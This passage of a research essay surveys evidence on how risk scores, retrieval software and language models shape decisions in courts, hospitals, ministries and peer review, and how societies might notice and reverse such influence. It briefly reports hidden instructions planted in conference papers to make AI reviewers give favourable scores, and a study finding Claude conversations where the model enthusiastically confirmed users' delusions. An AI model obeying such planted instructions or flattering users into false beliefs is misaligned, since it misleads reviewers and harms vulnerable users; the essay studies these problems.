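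The two trials also show that the average result in one court may be a poor guide to another. The same instrument was stricter than the judges in Wisconsin and more lenient than the judges in Utah. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) explores this problem by rerunning the Dane County trial with simulated judges who respond to the score to different degrees. A trial measures how particular people respond to advice, and their responses can change after it ends.

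### Wrong scores in child protection and the Dutch benefits scandal

A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created a direct test of automation bias. Child-protection staff there answer calls about suspected abuse or neglect and decide which ones to investigate. The county gave them a tool that uses government records to produce a risk score from 1 to 20. The fault caused the tool to miscalculate some of its inputs, so the staff sometimes saw scores that were too high or too low.

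In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova worked out what the scores should have been. The staff took notice of the tool, and their decisions changed after it arrived. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Although they didn't know about the fault, they had the caller's account and could look at the family's records themselves, which probably explains how they caught some of the errors.

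The result is encouraging but depends on that second source of information. Staff would have been less likely to spot the mistake if the records had contained it too. An official who sees only a score, or who has two minutes for each case, would also have less information to work with.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows how badly a welfare agency can treat people when officials and courts don't correct its suspicions. The tax administration, which paid parents a childcare allowance, used a self-learning model to choose which applications officials would check. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found that the model used whether an applicant was a Dutch national as a risk indicator, and called this discriminatory.

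A parliamentary committee published its report on the scandal, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), in December 2020. Officials had treated parents as fraudsters over small mistakes, such as missing paperwork or an unpaid part of the childcare fee. Many had to repay a year's allowance or more, which could be tens of thousands of euros, and struggled to find out what they had done wrong. The committee blamed ministers, parliament, the tax administration and the administrative courts, which had upheld the all-or-nothing approach for years. The government resigned in January 2021.

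The model influenced whom officials checked, but people wrote the repayment rules and chose to enforce them harshly. Investigators also targeted all the parents who used particular childcare agencies, which required no algorithm. Ministers could have softened the rules at any time. They may not have intended to ruin families, but they did intend to be strict, so the scandal is weak evidence that harm can occur with nobody in charge. It is better evidence that several institutions can each assume another has done the checking.

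### When hospitals predicted cost instead of illness

A case from American health care is a much better example of an unintended shift. Hospitals and insurers used commercial software to find patients with complex needs, who could then get extra nursing and easier access to appointments. The software predicted what each patient's care would cost the following year. Cost seemed a sensible proxy for need because sick people usually cost more and spending records are easy to obtain.

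*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, compared the scores with patients' medical records at a large teaching hospital. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. The software didn't use race. But health providers had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients faced more obstacles to getting care, so the software predicted lower costs for them.

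Its predictions of cost were accurate for both groups, so a check on its accuracy would have found little wrong. The fault became visible only when the researchers compared the scores with how ill patients were. They estimated that if equally ill patients had had equal priority, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of those who qualified automatically at the same hospital, instead of 17.7%.

Doctors reviewed some patients before enrolment and could have corrected for the software's errors, but they did so only slightly. Choosing a better target for the software to predict would have corrected much more. Child-protection staff in Allegheny County could recognise a wrong score from the details of a call, but a doctor reviewing one patient cannot easily see that the software ranks thousands of others too low.

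Many institutions used the same software, so the error could disadvantage the same group at each of them. Neither the developer nor the hospitals needed to intend this. The case supports three parts of the larger argument: decisions depended on the output, the proxy diverged from its purpose, and the errors were correlated. It offers less support for self-sustaining feedback, because patients who missed out on extra help might have cost less afterwards if they saw fewer doctors, or more if they ended up in emergency departments.

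The fault could also be corrected. After the researchers contacted the developer, it reproduced their result with national data on about 3.7 million patients. They then worked together on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84%. The developer could change what the algorithm predicted and had no strong reason to refuse. This doesn't establish that every hospital changed its practice, and finding the fault took researchers who could see both the scores and the medical records.

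Albright quotes the company's defence that the recommendation was "just one of many data elements" for choosing patients. But she found that recommendations changed judges' decisions in Kentucky even though the judges had plenty of other information, which counts against the idea that such advice is harmless when it is only one input.

### Agency laundering

When a hospital points to software and the software company points to doctors, patients may find that nobody will answer for a decision. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, define a specific wrong of this kind. An institution launders its agency when it meets all of these conditions:

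1. It is morally responsible for some matter.
2. It gives a process, person or other body a part in causing what happens.
3. It credits that process or body with qualities such as neutrality or reliability.
4. This hides how far the institution itself caused the result.
5. As a result, it fails to account properly for what happened.

In the simplest example, which involves no computer, the head of a university department wants to drop a subject without angering its supporters. He appoints a committee whose members he knows will vote to drop it, then tells everyone the committee decided. The other members of the department can no longer ask him for his real reasons. If he had appointed the committee because he believed in shared decisions, he would have nothing to hide, even if the vote went the same way.

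Houston's school district, they argue, did launder its agency. To help decide which teachers to dismiss, it used EVAAS, software that draws on pupils' test results. The district defended the software as a reliable measure of pupils' progress. But the American Statistical Association said in 2014 that most studies find teachers have only a small effect on such results. A dismissed teacher received an explanation based on a number that didn't measure what the district claimed. Challenging a score was impractical, because checking one teacher's would have meant recalculating everybody's.

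Rubel and colleagues reach a different conclusion about *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which a Wisconsin judge had consulted a commercial risk score called COMPAS before sentencing. The state's supreme court allowed this, but required judges to support their sentences with reasons independent of the score. Rubel and colleagues think this kept the judge answerable, but they acknowledge that a judge could be swayed by the score and find other reasons afterwards.

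Agency laundering differs from what the philosopher Andreas Matthias called a "responsibility gap" in 2004. He argued that some learning machines behave so unpredictably that nobody has enough control to be responsible for what they do. In agency laundering, somebody is responsible and has made this hard to see. An institution can even launder its agency by claiming that a responsibility gap exists. For example, a toy company might say it couldn't have predicted how its learning robot would behave, when it had never tested the robot around small children.

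Whether an outcome has a controlling agent is a separate question. The developer of the health software wasn't a controlling agent, because it didn't intend to disadvantage Black patients. But it chose cost as the target and could reasonably be asked why. Whether it also laundered its agency depends on how it answered. Rubel and colleagues leave open whether an institution can do so by accident.

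A human operator can also take the blame for a failure of the larger system, a role the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone." An agency might say that an official makes every final decision while giving that official too little time or training to disagree with the score. The right to override a score protects the public only if officials can use it. In Kentucky, judges could override a recommendation with a few words on the phone, and they did so constantly. They couldn't honestly have claimed that the recommendation forced them to release anyone. The legislature shared responsibility for the recommendation, though, because it had set the cutoff in a public law, where voters could see it and object.

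## Language models that search, summarise and draft for institutions

An official who doubts a risk score can usually check it against the case file, but may have no independent source to check if a language model also found the documents, summarised them and drafted the reply.

### From search to signature

Suppose a minister asks whether to extend a flood insurance scheme, and the department's archive holds 10,000 documents. In a common design called retrieval-augmented generation, a program first turns the question and every document into lists of numbers, known as embeddings. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program then scores the similarity between the question *a* and a document *b* as

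a·b / (|a| |b|)

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the effect. If the question is (4, 3), a report at (3, 4) scores 24/25, or 0.96, and a report at (0, 5) scores 15/25, or 0.60. The second report might describe the scheme's worst failure in the vocabulary of engineers instead of insurers. If the program keeps the top twenty documents and twenty others score above 0.60, the minister never hears of it.

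Ranking then determines which of the twenty the model reads, since it can take in only a limited amount of text at once. The summary reduces those to a page, where a minority view may shrink to half a sentence. The draft turns the page into a recommendation, usually a single one. The minister then signs, edits or refuses it. Refusing takes the most work, because someone has to go back to the archive and start again.

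Human staff narrow the options too, but a minister can ask a clerk what they left out and why. When software narrows them, the minister can find this out only if the designers made the software keep a record.

Outsiders can also target one of these steps. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) describes papers at ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference, that contained hidden instructions for AI reviewers to give favourable scores.

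### How much institutional text language models write

Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, looked for model-written passages in 4,209 written statements to the UK Parliament and 13,565 motions by members of the Swedish Parliament. They took texts from before ChatGPT, had language models summarise them and write new versions from the summaries, and trained a classifier to distinguish the originals from the new versions. The classifier gives each word and pair of words a weight, which is positive if the word or pair is typical of the models' writing, and adds up the weights. The table shows the share of texts the classifier flagged.

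| | UK, 2021 | UK, January to April 2026 | Sweden, 2021–22 | Sweden, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text | 0.1% | 2.1% | 0.03% | 6.5% |
| At least one paragraph | 2.4% | 15.5% | 1.0% | 9.4% |

Hardly anyone in parliament could have used a language model in the earlier periods, so those columns measure false alarms. None of the texts disclosed AI use.

The rise in whole texts is convincing because the classifier made only one mistake in each country's earlier period. The paragraph figures are less reliable. The UK figure had already risen to 3.5% in 2022, though ChatGPT was not released until the end of that November, so changes in subject or house style may also explain part of the later increase. The classifier could also miss text from models unlike those used to train it.

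*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) estimates the share of model-written text in a whole collection without judging each document. By late 2024 the share was up to 24% in corporate press releases and nearly 14% in United Nations press releases. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) checks the method on consumer complaints. The method estimated 1.8% when the true share was zero, and 4.6% when the true share was 2.5%. An error of about two points hardly matters for the press releases, but it matters a great deal for LinkedIn job postings, where the estimate was only about 3%.

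In the courts, much of the model-written text comes from the public. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined 12,842 complaints that people without lawyers had filed in US federal courts. It scored each one for even sentence lengths, varied vocabulary and words that language models overuse. Some people wrote like this before ChatGPT, so Cohen-Sasson subtracted the earlier share of such complaints from the later share. That left 13.9% of freely written complaints and 4.3% of those on the courts' standard forms, which leave less room for a model's prose. For the freely written complaints, a looser cutoff gave 15.4% and a stricter one gave 10.3%.

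People without lawyers brought 11.3% of federal civil cases before ChatGPT's release and 16.9% afterwards. Cohen-Sasson doesn't claim that AI caused the increase. Either way, courts have more to read, which gives them a reason to use summarising tools of their own.

Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, surveyed a random sample of federal judges in late 2025. More than 60% of those who replied had used an AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% used one weekly or daily. The most common use was legal research, according to Bloomberg Government's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (2026), so judges use these tools mainly for search. LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026) reports that 112 of the 502 judges replied. If none of the others had used AI, the share of the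 full sample that had used it would be about 13%.

Some judges have used language models for more than research. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) mentions a case in which the majority and the dissent traded competing ChatGPT queries about whether the danger of a hot car is common knowledge. Both sides published their queries, so readers could compare them, which they could not do if a judge consulted a model privately.

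Peer review, in which researchers assess one another's papers, has the highest figures for AI use and the most open dispute about them. Pangram Labs, which makes detection software, flagged 21% of 75,800 reviews for the 2026 ICLR conference as entirely AI-generated. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compares Pangram's detector with its own on the reviews of about 600 of the conference's papers. Pangram's classed 24% of these reviews as AI-generated and 32% as human reviews refined by a model, while the other detector gave 5% and 61%. Both therefore classed more than half of the reviews as generated or refined by a model, but their results differed on how often the model had supplied the opinions as well as the wording.

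*Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) finds that Pangram's detector mislabels about 3% of reviews that people wrote and a model only polished. That error rate is far too low to explain the 21%, but if every reviewer had used a model this way, it would still produce more than 2,000 false accusations among the 75,800 reviews. A third detector, in *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026), also shows AI-written reviews becoming more common between 2022 and 2025. It made no mistakes on 320 reviews from the same conference, but it had been trained on those reviews.

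### Whether the model's text changes what people decide

A detector analyses only wording, which is a poor guide to a model's influence. A statement would count as AI-generated if a minister settled the policy alone and had a model write it up, but not if the minister changed their mind after reading a model's summary and then wrote the statement by hand. All the figures above except the survey of judges cover only drafting.

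Experiments show that drafting help can change the writer's own opinion. Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked about 1,500 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that the researchers had set to favour one side. They argued for that side more often, and their answers to a later survey leaned the same way.

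In *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) tested the same idea with about 2,600 people and weightier subjects, such as the death penalty. Participants' opinions again moved toward the view the suggestions favoured, and most didn't notice the slant. Warning them about it, before or after they wrote, didn't remove the effect. Reading the same arguments in a plain list influenced participants less than getting them as suggestions while writing.

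These participants had no stake in what they wrote, and the researchers had deliberately slanted the assistants. A civil servant drafting a letter usually has instructions from a superior, and colleagues will read the draft. The participants were also surveyed soon after writing, so the results don't show how long the change lasts. Still, if many offices used an assistant with the same slant, their drafts would all be slanted in the same direction.

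*Can LLM Feedback Enhance Review Quality?* (Thakkar et al., 2025) reports a much larger experiment inside a working institution. At ICLR 2025, a model read thousands of randomly chosen reviews and privately advised the reviewers to fix vague, mistaken or rude comments. Of the reviewers who got such advice, 27% changed their reviews, and researchers who didn't know which version was which found the changed ones more informative. The model did influence the reviews, apparently for the better, but the organisers had given it a narrow task and left the scores to the reviewers.

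It is less clear whether model-written reviews affect which papers are accepted. *The AI Review Lottery* (Latona and colleagues, 2024) linked AI-assisted reviews to an acceptance rate 4.9 percentage points higher for borderline papers at ICLR 2024. *MELD* (2026) used a different detector and found that flagged reviews gave almost the same ratings as others in 2024 and 2025, with no consistent link to acceptance. Neither comparison was randomised, so the reviewers who used a model may differ from those who didn't.

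*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) looks at 8,015 papers that had at least one human review and one AI review. When one accepted and one rejected paper are picked at random, the accepted one has the higher average human score 82% of the time and the higher average AI score 71% of the time. The paper treats this as evidence that AI reviews are worse. But people made the final decisions after reading the reviews, and they may have given less weight to the ones that sounded like a chatbot. The AI reviews also resembled one another more than the human reviews did, so a second AI review added less information than a second human one.

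Federal courts may be similarly hard to persuade with polished prose. The complaints that Cohen-Sasson flagged contained more legal citations than the others, with a median of 6.0 per thousand words against 4.4, but courts dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the rest. The plaintiffs who filed them may have had weaker cases.

AI could also narrow what an institution pays attention to without making any single decision worse. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied about 41 million scientific papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations as those who didn't, but the papers that used AI covered a range of topics about 5% narrower. Each scientist seems to gain by moving to subjects with plenty of data, much as each news outlet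 gained by turning sensational, while the field as a whole explores less. The study is observational, and most of the tools it covers weren't language models, since they go back decades. It therefore provides some support for the worry about AI in research generally, but little evidence about chatbots that summarise papers.

### Irish judges and Wikipedia

The best evidence that an information intermediary can alter official reasoning comes from a study of Wikipedia rather than AI. For *Trial by Internet* (2022), Thompson, Flanagan and colleagues had law students write more than 150 Wikipedia articles about decisions of Ireland's Supreme Court, then published a randomly chosen half. Judges cited the decisions with published articles over 20% more often than the others. The increase came mainly from the High Court, where judges have heavier caseloads than those on the appeal courts. The wording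 of judgments also moved closer to that of the published articles, which suggests that judges or their assistants had read them.

Because the cases that got articles were chosen at random, their importance can't explain the extra citations. The study doesn't show that anyone won or lost a case because of Wikipedia. An extra citation may even have improved a judgment, if the judge would otherwise have missed a relevant decision.

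The result gives reason to expect that language models will influence judges at the search step, where judges mostly use them. It also shows the advantages of a public, editable article over a chatbot. Everyone sees the same article, its history records each change, and a lawyer who spots a mistake can correct it for all later readers. A chatbot's answer to one judge is private and may differ from its answer to the next. Researchers would also find it much harder to withhold half of a chatbot's answers and measure the effect.

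### The Chancellor Trap

Niu (2026) argues in *The Chancellor Trap* that a ruler can keep the right to decide while control passes to whoever routes the documents and writes the drafts. The model is imperial China. Tang emperors used palace eunuchs as messengers to send military orders faster than the civil service could. The messengers came to choose which reports reached the emperor first, and if he heard about a famine after approving a campaign, the news came too late to affect his decision. In 1380 the first Ming emperor abolished the post of chief minister to rule alone. He couldn't keep up with the paperwork, and secretaries began attaching a slip to each document with a proposed reply. The emperor could reject any proposal, but he usually approved it.

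Niu compares the messengers to retrieval software and the slips to a language model's drafts. Niu's third comparison is less apt. The Qin chancellor Zhao Gao brought the emperor a deer, called it a horse, and later prosecuted the officials who had disagreed. Niu likens this to models that learn from human ratings to agree with their users. But the officials who went along with Zhao Gao lied to the emperor because they feared the chancellor, whereas a flattering model agrees with its own user.

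The central mechanism is the cost of checking. Suppose a share *p* of drafts contain an error that a check would catch, each such error costs the signatory *L*, and a check costs *c*. Checking is worth the signatory's while only if

pL > c

Suppose checking a draft takes 30 minutes, one draft in 50 contains an error, and an error means ten hours of trouble for the official who signed. Checking saves the official an average of 12 minutes per draft, less than it takes, so a sensible official skips it. If the same error does the public harm equivalent to 100 lost hours, checking would save the public an average of two hours per draft, and someone ought to do it. These invented figures show how an official can reasonably sign drafts unread even though this is bad for everyone else.

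Better software can also make this problem worse. Niu cites tests by Magesh and colleagues (2024) in which leading legal research tools gave false information in roughly 17 to 33% of answers. At a 17% error rate, a check would save the official more than an hour and a half. As errors become rarer, officials have less reason to look for them, and the automation bias that researchers have found with simpler tools becomes harder to call a mistake.

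Niu tests one implication of the theory with data on ten wealthy democracies from 2016 to 2024. If digital administration keeps failures hidden, countries should have fewer publicly known AI failures as their administrations become more digital. Niu compares the United Nations' rating of each country's online government services with whether a public database of AI incidents recorded any there the following year. The database relies on press and investigative reports. Within a country, a rise of 0.1 on the rating's 0-to-1 scale was associated with a 10-percentage-point lower chance of any recorded incident. The rating had no clear link with the number of incidents per head.

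The result is statistically weak. The main estimate is about twice its standard error, which falls short of the usual threshold for significance with only ten countries. A second method passes the threshold, but it can use only the six countries that had incidents in some years and none in others. The United Nations also publishes its ratings only every two years, so the 80 yearly observations contain less information than 80 separate ratings would.

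Niu accepts that even a much stronger correlation could mean either that digital administrations hide their failures or that they have fewer. Niu leans toward the first explanation because of the Dutch benefits scandal and Australia's Robodebt scheme. In both cases, governments used automation to demand repayments from welfare recipients and left them to prove that they owed nothing. Both countries score highly for digital government, and both took years to stop the practice. But these failures came to light, so they can't show how many highly digital governments have few visible failures because little is going wrong.

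A more basic problem is that the panel doesn't measure the theory's cause. It measures the quality of government websites, not the use of models that draft for ministers, and most of the period it covers came before ChatGPT. The database also includes failures by private companies, which a ministry's paperwork would hardly conceal. The panel therefore provides almost no evidence about language models in offices, and the argument has to rest on the history and on the effort that checking takes.

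Zhao Gao wanted to rule, and the eunuchs had interests of their own. Retrieval software has no ambitions, but the staff or suppliers who set it up might. If they bias its results on purpose, they become controlling agents of a familiar kind, but even if nobody does, the department may still lose track of what the software leaves out. Niu proposes that the software log every document it finds but leaves out, with a reason. Auditors could use such a log to tell whether someone had biased the results on purpose, and to check whether certain kinds of evidence regularly go missing.

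### What private conversations with a model reveal

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for loss of control in single conversations. Two of the authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. The four analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They count a conversation as disempowering if it leads someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values.

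One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical requests. A stronger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each of the three dangers. No researcher read the conversations. The ratings mostly describe the potential for harm, because a transcript seldom shows what a person truly values or does next.

Severe potential for false beliefs was the most common of the three severe ratings, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In many of these, the model enthusiastically confirmed a user's belief that they were a prophet or that people were spying on them. Sharma and colleagues calculate that an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with this rating. Moderate or severe ratings of any kind were most frequent in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%, and stayed below 1% in software development.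 Signs of actual harm were rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and often acted on it. In 0.018%, they had done something they didn't stand by, such as sending a message the model wrote and regretting it.

The ratings are rough. More than 95% of the model's ratings came within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale, a rater that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The real rate of harm could also be higher, since people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

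Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common, especially from about June 2025, both overall and within the riskiest subjects. The researchers don't know why. New models came out around then, but people may also have grown more willing to confide in Claude, or a different group may have started leaving ratings.

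Users rated these conversations more favourably than average, except when they had already acted on the advice and regretted it. A company that trained its models only on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would therefore risk rewarding the behaviour. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model of the kind that developers use to score answers during training, and found that it neither strongly encouraged such responses nor reliably discouraged them.

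The low rates give institutions little reason for either reassurance or alarm, because the data come from consumer accounts and the severe cases mostly concern private crises. A briefing that left out one inconvenient report would probably be rated "none" or "mild", though it could matter more to a country than many bad messages to former partners. Sharma and colleagues suggest a link through competition. Teams of people and AI may outperform people working alone, and if the teams' output drifts from what their human members value, a growing amount of important work will drift with it. They argue for this link but don't test it.

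One of their own examples shows how looking at single chats can miss a larger harm. A person who cares about a forest but is short of time asks an assistant to write their comment on a plan to clear it, and the comment misstates their view. This is a small failure in one conversation. But if thousands of people did the same and the assistant softened every objection, the officials counting the replies would underestimate how much the public minded, even though each conversation would still look harmless.

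## Whether groups notice the shift and can reverse it

If officials undercount the objections to clearing a forest, they still have control as long as they find the mistake before the trees come down. They could phone some of the people who sent comments, discover that an assistant had softened what they wrote, and reopen the consultation. A group loses control only if this kind of correction fails. Correction could also happen in other ways. Users might leave an intermediary that serves them badly, or a competitor might offer a better one. Researchers might measure the harm, courts and regulators might order a change, and the public might resist.

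### Why users stay

Economists usually assume that people benefit from a product if someone would have to pay them to give it up. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on TikTok and Instagram with more than 1,000 American college students.

The researchers first asked students how much money they would need to deactivate an account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. They then asked the same question but told students that the other participants at their university would also be asked to deactivate. Finally, they asked how much students would pay, or need to be paid, for all the participants at their university, including themselves, to deactivate together. The researchers would later draw a sum at random and offer it only to students whose answers implied they would accept it, so a student who exaggerated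 could miss an offer worth taking.

The table shows the average answers, which the same team reports in *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026).

| Four weeks without the platform | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| User quits alone | Needs $55 | Needs $47 |
| User quits while others are asked to quit | Needs $39 | Needs $37 |
| Everyone quits, current users' answers | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
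| Everyone quits, non-users' answers included | Would pay $43 | Would pay $9 |

The average user is $24 worse off when everyone uses TikTok than on a campus without it. Quitting alone would cost that user another $55, leaving them $79 worse off. Each user therefore stays, for the same reason that each of the two news outlets kept publishing sensational stories.

This is more direct evidence of a coordination failure than Alexander's news stories, because the same people put a price on both quitting alone and quitting together. A lack of self-control can't easily explain the answers, because a student who wanted help to stop scrolling would get it from deactivating alone, but most wanted to be paid to do that. Among users who wished a platform didn't exist, the most common reason for staying was fear of missing out, which 76% gave for Instagram and 40% for TikTok. Only 5% of participants would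 have preferred a world without Maps, an app with no social side that the researchers included for comparison.

Not all users were trapped, however, since only about 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on having the platform on campus. Many others would have lost something if it had gone. The averages imply that those who gained from its removal could have compensated those who lost and still come out ahead, but nobody arranged such payments. The results also changed when users were asked whether they would prefer a world without the platform. Only 33% of TikTok users said yes, compared with 57% of Instagram users.

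Students may feel more pressure to keep up with their friends than older people do. Some of the researchers founded Nomo, a company that encourages groups to take breaks from social media together, so they have a commercial interest in the result. The experiment measured only whether students wanted the platforms, so it doesn't show whether the platforms misinformed them. It does show that people can notice a problem, dislike it and still stay.

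### Why a better competitor may not be enough

A company can keep its users by making life worse for people who leave. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that TikTok hides comments from people without accounts, and X hides full threads. The Bluesky experiment suggests that a competitor could offer a feed people enjoy more, but that competitor would still have to persuade groups of friends to move at about the same time.

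Having more platforms wouldn't necessarily help, because each could create its own pressure to join. A court dismissed a US government lawsuit over Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, but even a government victory might have left students with two platforms they felt they had to use. Requiring platforms to exchange posts would make leaving easier, since people could switch without losing contact with friends. US senators reintroduced a bill to require this, the ACCESS Act, in May 2025 after earlier versions had failed.

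A ministry that dislikes its summarising software can change supplier without losing touch with anyone, unlike a person who leaves a social network. But it first has to discover that the software is making mistakes, and switching may help little if the new supplier's model makes the same ones.

### What outsiders can measure

People used to have a rough idea of what their neighbours knew, because they could see the same front pages and evening news. A personalised feed is private and differs from everyone else's. *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* (Bodo, Helberger and colleagues, 2017) argues that this makes it harder for a society to examine itself and change course. With newspapers and television, anyone could easily find out who owned an outlet, how many copies it sold and who its audience was. No comparable records existed for personalised media.

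They also noted a lack of benchmarks. Even a complete record of everyone's feed wouldn't show that people's news had become less varied unless someone knew how varied it had been before.

Researchers have since found ways around some of these obstacles. A browser extension can record a volunteer's feed, as Milli's did on Twitter. But it can't show what non-volunteers see, what the company's own experiments found, or which posts the ranker considered and left out. The public learned of Facebook's 2019 internal report on European parties' complaints only two years later, when a newspaper obtained it. Until then, voters couldn't have demanded that the company correct the problem, though it could have done so on its own.

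Bodo and colleagues compared personalised media with banking, another secretive industry, where the law requires disclosures, stress tests and independent audits. They expected personalised media to lack such tools for the foreseeable future. Five years later, the European Union adopted versions of these tools in the Digital Services Act. The Act's strictest rules cover platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

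Article 40 of the Act gives researchers two ways to get data. Those who study risks to society can ask a platform for information already public on its site, such as posts and share counts. Since 29 October 2025, researchers have also been able to apply to a national regulator for data the company keeps private. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. The company can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or create a serious security weakness, but it must suggest another way to provide the information.

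With data access under the Act, researchers could study questions that they can't study with browser extensions, such as how a change in ranking affected millions of people who never volunteered for a study. But this access doesn't let them assign users to different feeds at random, so it will often be hard to tell what the ranking caused. It also doesn't cover software that a ministry uses internally, such as tools for reading its mail, because the Act regulates online services.

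Companies haven't always cooperated. In October 2025 the European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest platforms, reached a preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had made it too difficult for researchers to get public data. In December it fined X €120 million for the same reason, and also because X's paid blue checkmarks misled users and its public database of advertisements was inadequate.

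### What regulators can order

The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess each year whether their services create "systemic risks", including harm to public debate, elections, fundamental rights and the well-being of users. Platforms must consider how their recommender systems contribute, take reasonable steps to reduce the risks they find, and pay for an independent audit. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

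These duties suit harms that nobody intends. Price-fixing cases may require proof of an agreement, but the Act doesn't, so a platform has to deal with a serious risk even if it didn't intend it. But the company makes the initial assessment and knows far more about its system than the auditor does, so a lot depends on whether outsiders can check its conclusions.

The Act also gives users some control. As Bursztyn and colleagues note, platforms have to explain how their algorithms work and offer a feed that isn't based on profiling. But switching feeds may not undo the ranker's earlier effects, and one user's choice doesn't change what their friends see or what politicians post to rank highly.

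Enforcement has produced some changes. In August 2024 TikTok withdrew an EU programme that rewarded people for watching videos, less than four months after the Commission began investigating it. The case against X took almost two years to reach the December 2025 fine, which concerned transparency and deceptive design rather than the effects of X's ranking. The Commission went further in February 2026, when it took the preliminary view that TikTok's design was addictive. It objected to endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and the highly personalised recommender, and said that TikTok needed to change the basic design of its service. That view isn't final, and TikTok has a right to respond.

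Regulators can more easily prove that a company has blocked researchers than that its ranking has damaged public debate, so they tend to win cases about access first. This is slow, but those cases could produce the data regulators may need to bring cases about harm.

Other countries have tried to get around the problem of proof. Australia banned children under 16 from having social media accounts, a rule that doesn't require anyone to show what a ranking system does. A ban also addresses the trap, because a teenager misses less when friends leave too. Its success depends on how many children leave, since those who obey could feel more excluded if most of their friends evade the ban. The ban also doesn't address what adults read.

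American legislators have likewise concentrated on children. Nine states had passed laws on minors' use of social media by late 2025, and a bill in Congress, the Kids Off Social Media Act, would ban personalised recommendations for anyone under 17. Bursztyn and colleagues consider another option, a tax. In their sample, a tax high enough to make everyone quit would leave students better off on average. The effect of a smaller tax is harder to judge, because it would help people who don't use the platform but make the platform less useful to those who stay. Companies might also pay users to cancel out the tax.

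Problems have been simpler to correct where one supplier could fix the product for everyone, without millions of people having to change their habits. This was the case with the score that used health spending as a measure of illness. The RealPage settlement also changed software for many landlords at once, though it took a lawsuit.

### Whether people would resist

People might also force a change by striking, protesting or voting. Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks writers on gradual AI risk have neglected this. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), he criticises the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes the harm worse, and for showing people heading for disaster with hardly any opposition. He argues that societies also have reactions that counter harm, much as a thermostat turns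 the heating off when a room gets too warm.

Jedlička describes how such a reaction could develop. People interpret what a technology is doing to them, organise around that interpretation, and provoke others to organise against them. Workers and companies that depend on AI could form one political bloc, and people who had lost jobs or independence could form another. The conflict might begin before AI became powerful enough to justify it, because people also act on what they expect. He calls this kind of upheaval a "social singularity".

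His examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike for rules on the use of AI, and some activists have gone on hunger strike against its development. He also expects the United States, China and the EU to follow different paths because their institutions differ. If he is right, a country could notice what its intermediaries were doing by comparing itself with another.

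The criticism is a good reason to doubt any forecast in which people lose influence smoothly and everywhere. But the claim that the scenarios include only reinforcing feedback is too strong. Kulveit and colleagues discuss voting and dependence on workers as restraints on institutions, and argue that AI would weaken them. Jedlička's examples also show that people resist, but they don't show that resistance succeeds. He acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and describes how early choices can become hard to reverse. For example, Britain's dispute over the width of railway tracks ended with an 1846 law that set the course for the whole industry.

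Resistance also depends on information. The Luddites could see the machines and knew who owned them, but someone using a search tool can't see the reports it leaves out. Jedlička himself observes that when companies cut jobs, whom the public blames matters more than whether AI was the cause. People who blame the wrong cause may resist hard without addressing the real problem.

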